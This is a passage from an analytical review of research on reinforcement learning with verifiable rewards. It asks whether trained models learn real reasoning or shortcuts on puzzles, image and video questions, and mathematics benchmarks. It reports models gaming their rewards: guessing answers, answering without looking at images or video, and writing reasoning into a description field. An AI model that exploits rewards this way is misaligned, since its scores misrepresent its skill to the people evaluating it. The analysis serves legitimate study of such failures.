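Before training, the scheduling scores were about 24% for the number and 0.4% for the list. The answer-only reward raised the list score to 34% even though it gave no credit for lists, and Alam and Rastogi count this as a gain in reasoning. On subsequences, the same reward raised the number score but the list score stayed low, and they attribute this gain to heuristics or formatting.

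The paper also reports a pass@256 of about 60% for the schedules of the two list-trained models, which is lower than their reported self-consistency. One of these figures must be wrong, because if the majority answer is correct, at least one of the sampled answers is correct too.

Within a few updates of answer-only training on subsequences, the model stopped writing a chain of thought and gave only short final answers. Its 256 answers to each question were nearly always the same. A small bonus for format kept the responses long, and nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% before training. But the model didn't work through the code to find its answer, and its accuracy was about the same as without the bonus.

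To find out what the models relied on, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict each model's answers from features of the column, such as its length, how often neighbouring numbers increase, and the results of crude methods like counting each new record high. These features explained essentially none of the variation in answers before training, 74% after answer-only training, and 87% after training with the format bonus.

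This result shows that the trained models respond to the column in a regular way, but doesn't identify a shortcut. Some of the features closely approximate the right answer, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved the puzzle properly. They explained 78% and 84% of the variation for the two models trained on lists, which were more accurate than the answer-only model.

A right number with a wrong list doesn't prove that the model was guessing, either. Patience sorting, a card-sorting method, finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence by dealing the numbers into piles and counting the piles, without recording the list. But patience sorting is always right, and the answer-only model was right only 58% of the time. According to the OEIS counts, a rule that always gives the most common length for a column's size would be right for 44% to 54% of the orderings of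 four to nine numbers, before any filtering. The model may therefore have used little more than the size of the column. Scoring such a rule on the test set would have been an easy check.

Rewarding the list removes most of the benefit of guessing, because a column of 16 numbers has 65,536 possible lists. The rise in correct lists from 8% to about 40% overstates the improvement in skill, since the answer-only model wasn't rewarded for writing a correct list. Accuracy on the number is a fairer comparison because all three rewards encourage getting it right. On that measure, the prefix reward's 12-point advantage is well beyond chance, but the exact-list reward's 5-point advantage could be noise.

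Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a similar loss of reasoning on other puzzles. They cut off chains of thought at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of the final answer. On 19 of 40 tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after RLVR than before. On tasks where the reasoning neither affected the answer nor let another model work out the answer, a 3B model trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher than one trained to reason first.

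Although the reasoning had low importance, the model could learn to solve these tasks better by reasoning in a way that RLVR alone had not taught it. For eight of the tasks, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model. After RLVR, its accuracy reached as much as 63%, compared with about 30% without the fine-tuning.

### A sorted list that does not determine the schedule

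The scheduling results also raise doubt about whether the trained models used the standard method. That method starts by sorting the activities by end time, and the models often began their responses with a supposedly sorted list. Alam and Rastogi extracted these lists and found that only about 2% were in exactly the right order, even for the models trained on lists. The longest stretch in the correct order covered about half of the activities, up from a quarter before training.

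They conclude that the sorted list is mostly superficial and doesn't determine the final schedule. However, a sorting mistake doesn't always change the schedule. If we swap activities 1 and 2 in the example, the method still gives 5, 2, 4. The models may therefore have learned a rough version of the algorithm, or a different way of choosing activities that fit together. The higher list scores are good evidence of improvement on this puzzle, but they don't show that the model carries out the algorithm it describes.

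Rewarding only the sorting step led the model to give the entire sorted list as its final answer, ignoring the overlaps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. A reward that combined sorting, number and list restored accuracy but didn't improve the sorting.

Here, the length of training with the sorting reward clearly mattered. After 10 updates, the model recovered when Alam and Rastogi switched to the answer-only reward. After 20 or 30, recovery was much harder, and after 30 the model no longer improved even on its training questions. This is probably because nearly every group of rollouts then contained only wrong answers, and such groups have no effect under GRPO.

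### Finding the input from the output

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) describes a model that uses a general method on its training tasks but stops using it on harder ones, whereas the model in the subsequence puzzle avoided the general method even in training. In each task, the model is given a short program and an output made of digits, and must find several inputs that would produce that output. The verifier runs the program on each proposed input, and extra answers lower the score, so listing many candidates doesn't help.

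One program computes the difference between each digit and the next, ignoring the sign and comparing the last digit with the first. Suppose the output is "22" and we need to find the input, two digits $a$ and $b$. Both output digits give the same equation, $|a-b| = 2$, which has solutions such as 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole inputs such as 00, 01 and 02 and test each one. Enumeration works well enough here, where 16 of the 100 possible inputs are right, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer strings.

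Mono is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 18 programs for which several inputs can give the same output. The training tasks had outputs of four to six digits and required the model to give two inputs. On six new programs with the same settings, Mono scored about 91% and used derivation 85% of the time.

Mono did much worse on harder tasks. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on questions that only added more inputs, but fell to 6% on programs whose inputs and outputs differ in length. On the three hardest test sets, Mono used derivation less than half the time, and in most failures it kept trying digits until it ran out of space. Repeated questions are an unlikely cause, since the 200 updates used only 3,200 questions from a set of 50,000.

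Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training tasks with bijective ones, in which each output has exactly one input. Each of these tasks has a single answer, so they resemble the tests less than the original tasks do. Yet the resulting model, Mixed, did better on the programs that change length. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses using derivation |
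|---|---|---|
| Mono | 5.3 | 48.3 |
| Mixed | 21.7 | 93.3 |

Adding more programs of the original kind didn't produce this improvement, so greater variety alone doesn't explain it. The improvement also appeared with a different set of programs.

The change of strategy can explain only part of the gain. Even if all of Mono's correct answers came from derivation, only 11% of its derivations would have been correct. At that rate, using derivation 93% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%, less than half of Mixed's. Either Mixed carried out its derivations better, or Mono used enumeration on the questions that were easiest to solve by derivation.

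Pang and Wang's method of labelling the strategies adds to the uncertainty. They used another language model as a judge, and it agreed with their own labels on 96 of 100 responses. But the judge put responses that got stuck repeating themselves in a separate category, even if they had started with a sound derivation, and the study counts that category as enumeration. The share of derivation therefore depends partly on how many responses got stuck.

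Pang and Wang have some evidence that Mono chose its strategy in advance. A simple classifier could use Mono's internal activity from before it had written any reasoning to predict the label better than the program and test set alone would allow. For Mixed, the classifier could do this only after the model had analysed the program. The classifier might still have picked up properties of individual questions, such as output length.

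### Information per reasoning step

Pang and Wang explain the difference between the strategies by how much information each step provides. If there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers and $|\mathcal{Y}^*|$ correct ones, finding a correct answer takes

$$D = \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^*|} \text{ bits}$$

For example, suppose a bijective program reverses its input and adds 1 to every digit, turning 9 into 0. A six-digit output has a million possible inputs, only one of them correct, so $D$ is 19.9 bits. Deriving one digit cuts the possibilities by a factor of ten, which provides 3.3 bits, so six steps are enough. Rejecting one complete guess provides about 0.0000014 bits. With ten digits, derivation takes ten steps, while there are ten billion candidates to enumerate.

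Pang and Wang then connect this to the reward. Let $p(s_t)$ be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from the text it has written by step $t$. For a response with reward $R$ (1 or 0), the changes in this chance add up to

$$R - p(s_0) = \sum_t \left[p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)\right]$$

If the chance of success starts at 10%, rises to 60% when the model writes down the right equation and reaches 100% at the end, the equation accounts for 50 of the 90 percentage points gained. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but over many responses, tokens that improve the chance of success appear more often in the successful ones. On average, GRPO therefore reinforces each token according to how much it helps, even though the verifier doesn't check the steps.

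This argument holds for average credit, but credit isn't the same as information. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% provides one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 100%, yet the credit is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A step that would be very informative for a more capable model also earns little credit if the current model usually makes a mistake later.

More importantly, the calculation covers only training questions. A lucky guess at the length of a subsequence can earn a lot of credit, because a single token raises the chance of success from about half to 1. So the argument explains the short guesses in the subsequence puzzle as easily as the derivations here. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes another outcome, in which many models trained mainly on final answers drift towards trying one tentative branch after another.

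Pang and Wang tested their explanation by reducing the maximum response length and, separately, by restricting the digits allowed in the answer. Both changes made derivation more common, but Mixed remained the most accurate model overall. When three quarters of the training tasks were bijective, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate than when half were. It made more mistakes carrying out the method and sometimes gave fewer answers than the question required.

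### When training selects the general method

Both studies found that rewarding only the outcome can improve reasoning but doesn't reliably do so. Both also found a remedy that gave the general method an advantage it had lacked in the original training. Rewarding the full list made guessing the length useless, and asking for a unique input made enumeration much less likely to succeed.

The two failures seem to have different causes. The subsequence model probably learned a shortcut, because its method was already unsound on the training questions. Mono's method was sound in training, and even enumeration would find the answer given enough time. Mono's method failed to transfer, which checking its training responses would not have revealed.

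*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives a condition that helps to explain the subsequence result. In its mathematical model, training reinforces a step only if choosing that step raises the chance of success. This depends both on whether the step is right and on what the model being trained will do afterwards.

In their simplest example, a model makes two choices between A and B. Choosing A twice always earns the reward, choosing B twice earns it half the time, and mixing the two never does. If the model chooses A with probability $p$, starting with A succeeds with probability $p$, and starting with B succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. A has the advantage only if

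$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{3}$$

A model that starts below one third settles on B and stays at 50% accuracy, even though a perfect method is available. Guessing the length of a subsequence is like B because it is right about half the time and takes no further work, while the algorithm is like A because it earns reward only if the model completes every step. By this reasoning, longer training would reinforce guessing.

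The starting model therefore matters a lot. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions about probabilities in causal graphs. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* reports that RLVR improved the solving strategy only in models that were already competent enough. Pang and Wang chose their model because its ability lay in a suitable range. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic inversion task after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 updates, so the failure they describe may be hard to observe in much weaker or stronger models. Alam and Rastogi saw similar trends with Llama-3.1-8B, but their tests also used the same generator and format as the training questions.

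Synthetic tasks can show why a model fails, but it's less clear how well their results carry over to ordinary problems. Without any further training, Mixed averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for Mono and 35.1% for the original model. Most of Mixed's gain over the original comes from three small competition tests, where the percentages correspond to nine more correct answers out of 100. On MATH500, the three models scored within 1.4 points of each other, and Mixed scored lowest.

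## Image and video questions answered without looking

An experimenter can test for shortcuts in picture questions without knowing what the shortcuts are, by removing the picture. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording, the answer options or the model's general knowledge. In HiToM, by contrast, someone had to discover the rule about who leaves first before anyone could test it.

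*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of video questions whose text reveals the answer. One asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the correct answer is that it becomes more colourful. Another asks where someone is pouring cooking oil. The options include the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, and only the wok makes sense.

Uneven answer frequencies can also let a model answer correctly without looking at the image or video. If 40 of 100 questions about the number of people in a photograph have the answer "two", a model that always answers "two" scores 40%. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test is always the third, a model that always picks the third option scores 100%.

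### Scores without the picture

On VideoMME, a video benchmark with four options per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2% from the text alone. Some of those answers were probably lucky. Suppose the model can work out a share $s$ of the answers from the text and guesses the rest at random. Then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{4} = 0.582$$

which gives $s$ = 0.44. For GPT-5, which scored 48.2%, the share is 31%. The statement by Zhang and colleagues that 40–60% of questions in popular video benchmarks can be answered from text alone is therefore too high for this benchmark, because it counts lucky guesses.

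Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for guessing when they compare scores with and without the image:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the untrained model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, while guessing gives 37.7%. Without images, the model therefore keeps 83% of its total accuracy but only 27% of its accuracy above guessing. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the corresponding figures are 85% and 66%.

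These scores come from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning on such questions. Models acquire language priors, or expectations about which answers are likely, from their earlier training data. In an example from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), models shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible often answer "2". A model that ignores pictures after RLVR may have ignored them before, so testing only the trained model without images can't show that RLVR caused this.

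### Describing the image before answering

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) reported that GRPO teaches models to ignore images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 273,000 questions from 11 datasets of charts, documents, diagrams and photographs, rewarding correct answers and the required format. By their account, the model wrote short, uninformative chains of thought and relied on patterns in the question's wording. This worked on easy training questions but failed on harder new ones.

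The evidence consists of example responses and benchmark scores, and doesn't include a test with the images removed. In one example, the model must count the shipments in a plot that contained exactly 56 boxes. It writes that it needs to look for 56 in the plot, then answers 1 when the right answer is 0. It may have ignored the plot or misread it.

As a remedy, Xia and colleagues required the model to describe the image in detail before reasoning. They also added a caption reward, which the description earns if the language part of the same model answers the question correctly from the description alone. The instructions for this check are to reject descriptions that contain reasoning or solutions, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by writing the answer into the description. The caption reward has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the final answer.

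The table shows the effect of each part, in percent. The training questions were about charts for the first two benchmarks and about photographs for the last two.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with description | GRPO with description and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
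| MMBench | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from requiring a description. The caption reward added about 2 points on each benchmark. Trained on all 11 datasets, the complete method scored 69.4% on MathVista, compared with 61.8% for ordinary GRPO.

The improvement on MathVista and MathVision also depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The complete method started with a high penalty and gradually lowered it. With a constant penalty of the usual strength, the trained model scored only 60.9% on MathVista and 19.3% on MathVision, about the same as the untrained model. With a weaker constant penalty, the model wrote its reasoning in the space for the description and left the reasoning section empty.

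The caption reward also can't make the model look when the text reveals the answer. For the cookie question, the language part could answer correctly from almost any description. Ordinary GRPO left most scores close to where they started, which shows that it taught the model little that transferred, but not that the model looked less than before.

### A video model tracked during training

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, repeatedly tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct during training with a version of GRPO on video questions from an unnamed dataset. Training did not change the part of the model that processes images.

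The test set had 640 five-option questions about the order of actions in a video, taken from another source, NExT-QA. The model answered each question twice, once with the normal video and once with its frames in random order. The visual-hacking score is the share of questions that got the same answer both times. A high score is supposed to mean that the model isn't using the video. Random answers to the shuffled videos would give a score of about 20%.

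Xu also used shuffled videos in training, to penalise answers that don't depend on the order of the frames. The reward was

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and $f$ is 1 for the required format. The term $h$ is 1 if the answer is right and stays the same after shuffling. The strength of the penalty is λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary RLVR.

The main run without a penalty lasted 500 steps, and a second run with a different random seed lasted 80. In both, the visual-hacking score stayed at about 75–78% until around step 16, then rose sharply until around step 24. It levelled off at 91% in the main run and 90% in the second. The standard error is below 2 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

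This slow start, fast rise and plateau resemble the toy model's shortcut curve, but the rise took only about eight steps, and hundreds of further steps added little. The model already gave the same answer to about three quarters of the shuffled videos in the first steps, which suggests that it brought most of this behavior to training. RLVR then raised that share by roughly 15 percentage points.

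Xu then trained one model at λ = 1 and one at λ = 2, for 150 steps each. The table shows average results on the plateau, in percent. The last column is accuracy minus the share of answers that were right and unchanged.

| λ | Visual-hacking score | Accuracy | Right and unchanged | Right and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

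The penalty clearly reduced the visual-hacking score, but accuracy fell by 27 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2. Xu interprets the lost points as inflation from the shortcut, and the remaining accuracy as a "substantial vision-grounded core". By the study's own measure, however, the share of questions with correct answers that depended on frame order rose only from 4% to 17%. Even at λ = 2, most correct answers stayed the same after the frames were shuffled.

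The reward may explain part of the lost accuracy. At λ = 1, a right answer that doesn't change when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1. At λ = 2, the right answer earns −1. If the model can't make its answer depend on the order of the frames, it earns more reward by answering wrongly.

It's also uncertain how well the visual-hacking score measures whether a model is watching the video. If a video shows someone cracking an egg and then frying it, a viewer can work out the order from shuffled frames. Shuffling also leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas the counterfactual rewrites of theory-of-mind stories change it. A model that became better at recognising what happens in individual frames could therefore get a higher score. The study doesn't include a test with no video, which would show how many of the right answers came from the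 text. It also doesn't show that the unpenalised model became less accurate on new questions, which we would expect if it had learned a harmful shortcut.

The run at λ = 1 suggests that the behaviour is reversible. Its visual-hacking score first rose to about 89%, almost as high as without the penalty, and later fell to 67%. To test whether the penalty's timing matters, Xu took three checkpoints from the main run and continued each for 50 steps at λ = 1. The visual-hacking score fell to 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise and to about 74–78% when it began during the rise. When the penalty began after the rise, the score stayed between 78% and 88%.

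This fits how GRPO works, since the model learns little once nearly every rollout is right and unchanged. But 50 steps may have been too few to reverse an established behavior, since the run at λ = 1 had 150. That run also casts doubt on the value of early intervention, because the score still climbed to 89% with the penalty applied from the first step. Only the training without a penalty had a second seed, so the differences in timing may partly reflect variation between runs.

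Xu also compared the model's internal activity at the three penalty strengths. The middle layers seemed to differ most, while the early and final layers hardly changed. The differences were within the range expected from sampling variation, so the comparison doesn't show how the behaviour arises.

### Training with grey rectangles

Ye and colleagues removed the pictures from training as well as testing. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, under four conditions: with the real diagram, a text description of it, no image, or a plain grey rectangle. The table gives percent accuracy on 601 new problems, averaged over three seeds.

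| Training condition | Tested with diagrams | Tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.5 | 6.8 |
| Real diagrams | 41.3 | 10.4 |
| Text descriptions | 34.6 | 10.5 |
| No images | 31.2 | 11.2 |
| Grey rectangles | 30.0 | 10.0 |

Training with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams produced about half of the gain from training with real diagrams, and 78% of it for a model with 7 billion parameters. Reported improvements in visual reasoning after RLVR can therefore include large gains that don't depend on the training images.

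These gains probably came from the model learning to make better use of information it could already get from a diagram, for instance by improving its geometry. They don't show that it learned to answer without looking, because all the trained models did badly when tested without images. Better formatting explains little of the gain, since training on grey rectangles still produced 51% of the gain from training on real diagrams on the 497 problems for which the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

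Ye and colleagues also found evidence that longer training does harm. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, they tracked performance on 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair came with the same question about a named point, but the right answers differed. The model had to get both right, so a model that ignored the plots would always fail.

Before training, the model solved 45.5% of the pairs. Between steps 100 and 400, the share fell by 7.0 points to 40.7% in one run and by 5.2 points to 41.3% in the other. Both declines were larger than chance would usually produce. Accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% before training to 43.6% and 45.3% at step 400, so an experimenter who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the decline.

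These figures compare early and late checkpoints of the same runs, so they are stronger evidence on duration than a comparison of separate short and long runs. But they don't isolate the effect of repeated questions. The 100-step runs had already gone through their 1,288 problems about 40 times, with no clear change on the plots. The longer runs also used a different reward and selection of problems, and trained the part of the model that processes images, any of which may have contributed to the decline.

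It is also unclear whether a shortcut replaced the lost skill. The three models trained on grey rectangles each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and the failed pairs were largely the same across the three. All three models were wrong on 40 plots from these pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. At least one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake on 29 of those 39. The training diagrams can't have caused errors in models that never saw them, so training may have strengthened tendencies that the untrained model already had.

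*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to separate new failures from inherited ones. Its newly rewarded failure rate is the share of reward hacking, as judged by a stronger model, among responses that earn more reward than those of the model before reinforcement learning. If this share is higher than the share among all responses, the gains in reward come disproportionately from failures. But the measure doesn't check whether the earlier model failed on the same questions. The experiments also used flawed rewards, such as one that favoured refusing to answer, so they provide little evidence about training in which every rewarded answer is right.

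In other experiments, reinforcement learning improved models' use of images. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, improved from 42.2% to 51.9% accuracy on separate questions about the game's images. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same images brought no improvement. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently increased the attention models pay to the image while reasoning, but their visual ability did not improve steadily. A player has to see the grid to choose good moves, so the game rewards using the image in a way that many picture questions don't.

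### Questions that need the picture

Zhang and colleagues tried to create such a reason by filtering the training data. They gave GPT-5-mini the text of 263,071 questions about videos and images, and discarded the 30.9% that it answered correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest for 700 steps with GRPO. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three video benchmarks for different numbers of video frames. The second figure in each cell covers only the questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from the text.

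| Training data | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 / 42.9 | 56.1 / 44.4 | 57.2 / 46.3 |
| All questions | 52.0 / 41.7 | 53.9 / 43.1 | 53.3 / 42.9 |
| Filtered questions | 56.8 / 45.2 | 58.5 / 47.6 | 59.5 / 47.9 |

The model trained on filtered questions did best throughout, but its advantage of 5 to 6 points over the full data overstates the effect of filtering. The full-data scores come from an existing model, Video-R1, whose training also included a supervised warm-up. An SFT version of the same starting model scored only 50.9% with 16 frames, so the warm-up may account for part of the gap. The filter also removes easy questions, which teach little under GRPO. Training on a random selection of the same size, or one matched for difficulty, would help separate these effects.

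The drops in accuracy after training on the full data don't fit the idea that the model learned to rely on text, either. With 16 frames, accuracy fell by 2.6 points overall but by only 1.2 points on the questions that seem to need the video. It must have fallen more on the questions with revealing text, where a model that relied on the wording should have done well.

Ye and colleagues generated questions whose wording reveals almost nothing about the answer. One asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, without naming the point. The point is at (−1, −1) in one version of the plot and at (6, −1) in the other, so the same question has two answers. Without the plots, the untrained 7B model answered correctly in only 133 of 46,080 attempts.

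Training on such plots, which had 8 or 12 points, raised accuracy on plots with 20 points from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. This time, training on grey rectangles barely improved accuracy. Averaged over four seeds, models trained for 30 steps on real plots scored 35.4 percentage points higher than those trained on grey rectangles. Since the questions, reward and training length were the same, this difference must come from the pictures.

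Adding a text description of each plot to the training questions reduced the gain after 30 steps from 32.3 to 12.0 points, although the model still received the plots and earned nearly the full reward. The supplied description often let the model answer without examining the plot, whereas Visionary-R1 encouraged the model to examine the image by requiring it to write its own description.

Longer training helped in this case. The training reward exceeded 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on new plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

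The skill also carried over to the separate set of plot pairs, where the 7B model's score rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But training only on plots for 30 steps lowered accuracy on ordinary picture questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss, and the model scored 51.9%. The mixture still produced more than 80% of the gain on the 20-point plots, although Ye and colleagues ran each mixture only once.

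## Mathematics tests that resemble the training set too closely

Developers usually test a mathematics model on problems set aside from its training collection. This test catches a model that has memorised problems, but a model that relies on a shortcut, such as adding up every number, can still pass.

### Training on the test questions

To find out how much it still matters to keep test questions out of training, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, both with GRPO. They then gave both models the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the advantage of having practised the test itself:

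$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{test}}$ is the test score of the model trained on the test questions, and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the test score of the model trained on the training questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, $P_{\text{test}}$ was 74.00% and $P_{\text{train}}$ was 74.04%, which gives an OPG of −0.05%. The table shows the 7B model's scores in percent.

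| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

The gap was also small (0.2% to 1.1%) for Llama-3-8B and for question sets on medicine, logic and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that these test sets can no longer distinguish generalization from pattern matching.

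However, we would also expect a gap near zero from a model that had learned to solve this kind of problem in general. Like a model that adds every number in a problem, it gets the same score whichever part of the collection it trained on. The OPG can therefore reveal memorised answers, but we can't use it to distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that understands the problems.

The model trained on the test questions hadn't memorised much either, since it still got 26% of them wrong. More training would probably open a gap, as in the 20-epoch run on MATH, where eventually only the score on the training problems kept rising.

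On MATH, training the 7B model on a tenth of the questions raised its score to 73.6% and achieved over 90% of the gain from training on all of them. This result fits the view that training mainly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. On GSM8K, though, training on a tenth of the questions produced hardly any improvement.

With SFT on written solutions, the OPG on MATH was 34.6%. The model scored 64.2% after training on the test questions and 42.0% after training on the training questions. Both scores are below the untrained model's 68.8%, so fine-tuning made the model worse, though less so when it trained on the test questions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless present this as the normal gap that reinforcement learning has closed. The SFT figures for HeadQA are also doubtful. At both model sizes, the published score after training on the test questions is identical to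 the untrained model's, which looks like a copying error.

### Harder and less similar problems

Chen and colleagues then looked for narrow gains that an ordinary train-test split would hide. They divided MATH into five levels of difficulty, trained a separate model on each level and tested every model on 40 problems from each level. The table shows some of the results for the 3B model, in percent.

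| Trained on | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Level 1 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 32.5 | 72.0 |
| Level 3 | 97.5 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 77.0 |
| Level 5 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 47.5 | 78.5 |

The model trained on the easiest problems scored 97.5% on level 1 and 32.5% on level 5, and Chen and colleagues take this drop as a sign of shallow heuristics. But the untrained model's score fell just as steeply, from 92.5% to 22.5%. If anything, training on the easiest problems helped with the hardest ones.

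Training on hard problems seems to have helped more. The model trained on level 5 solved 13 more of the 200 test problems than the one trained on level 1. But the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its score on these same 200 problems, which somewhat inflates all the gains. For the 7B model, no training level raised the average by more than 2.5 points, or five problems.

A related comparison tested each model on all five sets of training problems. At each difficulty level, the model trained on that level did best, and its advantage grew with difficulty. The models' overall averages were nearly identical, which hid these differences. Memorisation may account for part of the pattern, because each model had already seen the problems at its own level.

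In another test, Chen and colleagues varied how much the problems resembled the training set. They used a program that converts each problem's text into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar content are close together. From 44,785 problems, they chose 2,000 that were close together for training, sorted the rest into five groups by distance from those, and sampled 80 from each group. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

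| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.5 | +5 | +1.25 | −2.5 |

They call the negative values a "performance inversion" and conclude that training instilled a harmful bias. But with 80 problems, the 7B model's loss of 2.5 points is only two problems. If ten answers changed, six for the worse and four for the better, the score would fall by that amount, and ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about three quarters of the time.

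The downward trend is more convincing than the losses. If distance had no effect, five values would be in strictly falling order only once in 120 times. Both models show this order, but they share the same test problems, so they aren't independent evidence. A gain that shrinks with distance need not come from a shortcut, since a student who practises only geometry also improves more in geometry than in algebra. The groups may also differ in difficulty, which would change how much room there was to improve.

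### Problems with a false rule

In the third test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems to include a false rule that the model being tested had to follow. One problem is to find the number of divisors of 12. Since 12 = 2² × 3, the normal method is to add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The rewritten problem defines the number of divisors as the sum of those results, so the expected answer is 3 + 2 = 5. The model multiplied anyway and answered 6.

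After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The 3B model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "consistently" recite what they have memorised instead of reasoning. That word is too strong, because the 7B model applied the false rule correctly in about two fifths of cases.

They also don't report how the models scored on the rewritten problems before reinforcement learning. The models had already learned the normal rules of arithmetic in earlier training, so they may have ignored the false rules just as often then. The drop therefore can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

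It is also unclear whether ignoring the rule is a failure of reasoning, because 12 really does have six divisors and a model may treat the new rule as a mistake in the question. The counterfactual theory-of-mind stories avoided this conflict because a character can dislike something without contradicting any established fact. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, but at least one printed example is inconsistent, since it defines speed as time divided by distance and then gives the correct answer in kilometres per hour.

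### From mathematics to programming, law and medicine

Testing a model on subjects further from its training data is a stricter test of transfer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one each on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Each copy made one pass through 40,000 questions. The table gives percent accuracy on nine of the 16 benchmarks.

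| Benchmark | Untrained | Mathematics training | Programming training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
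| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

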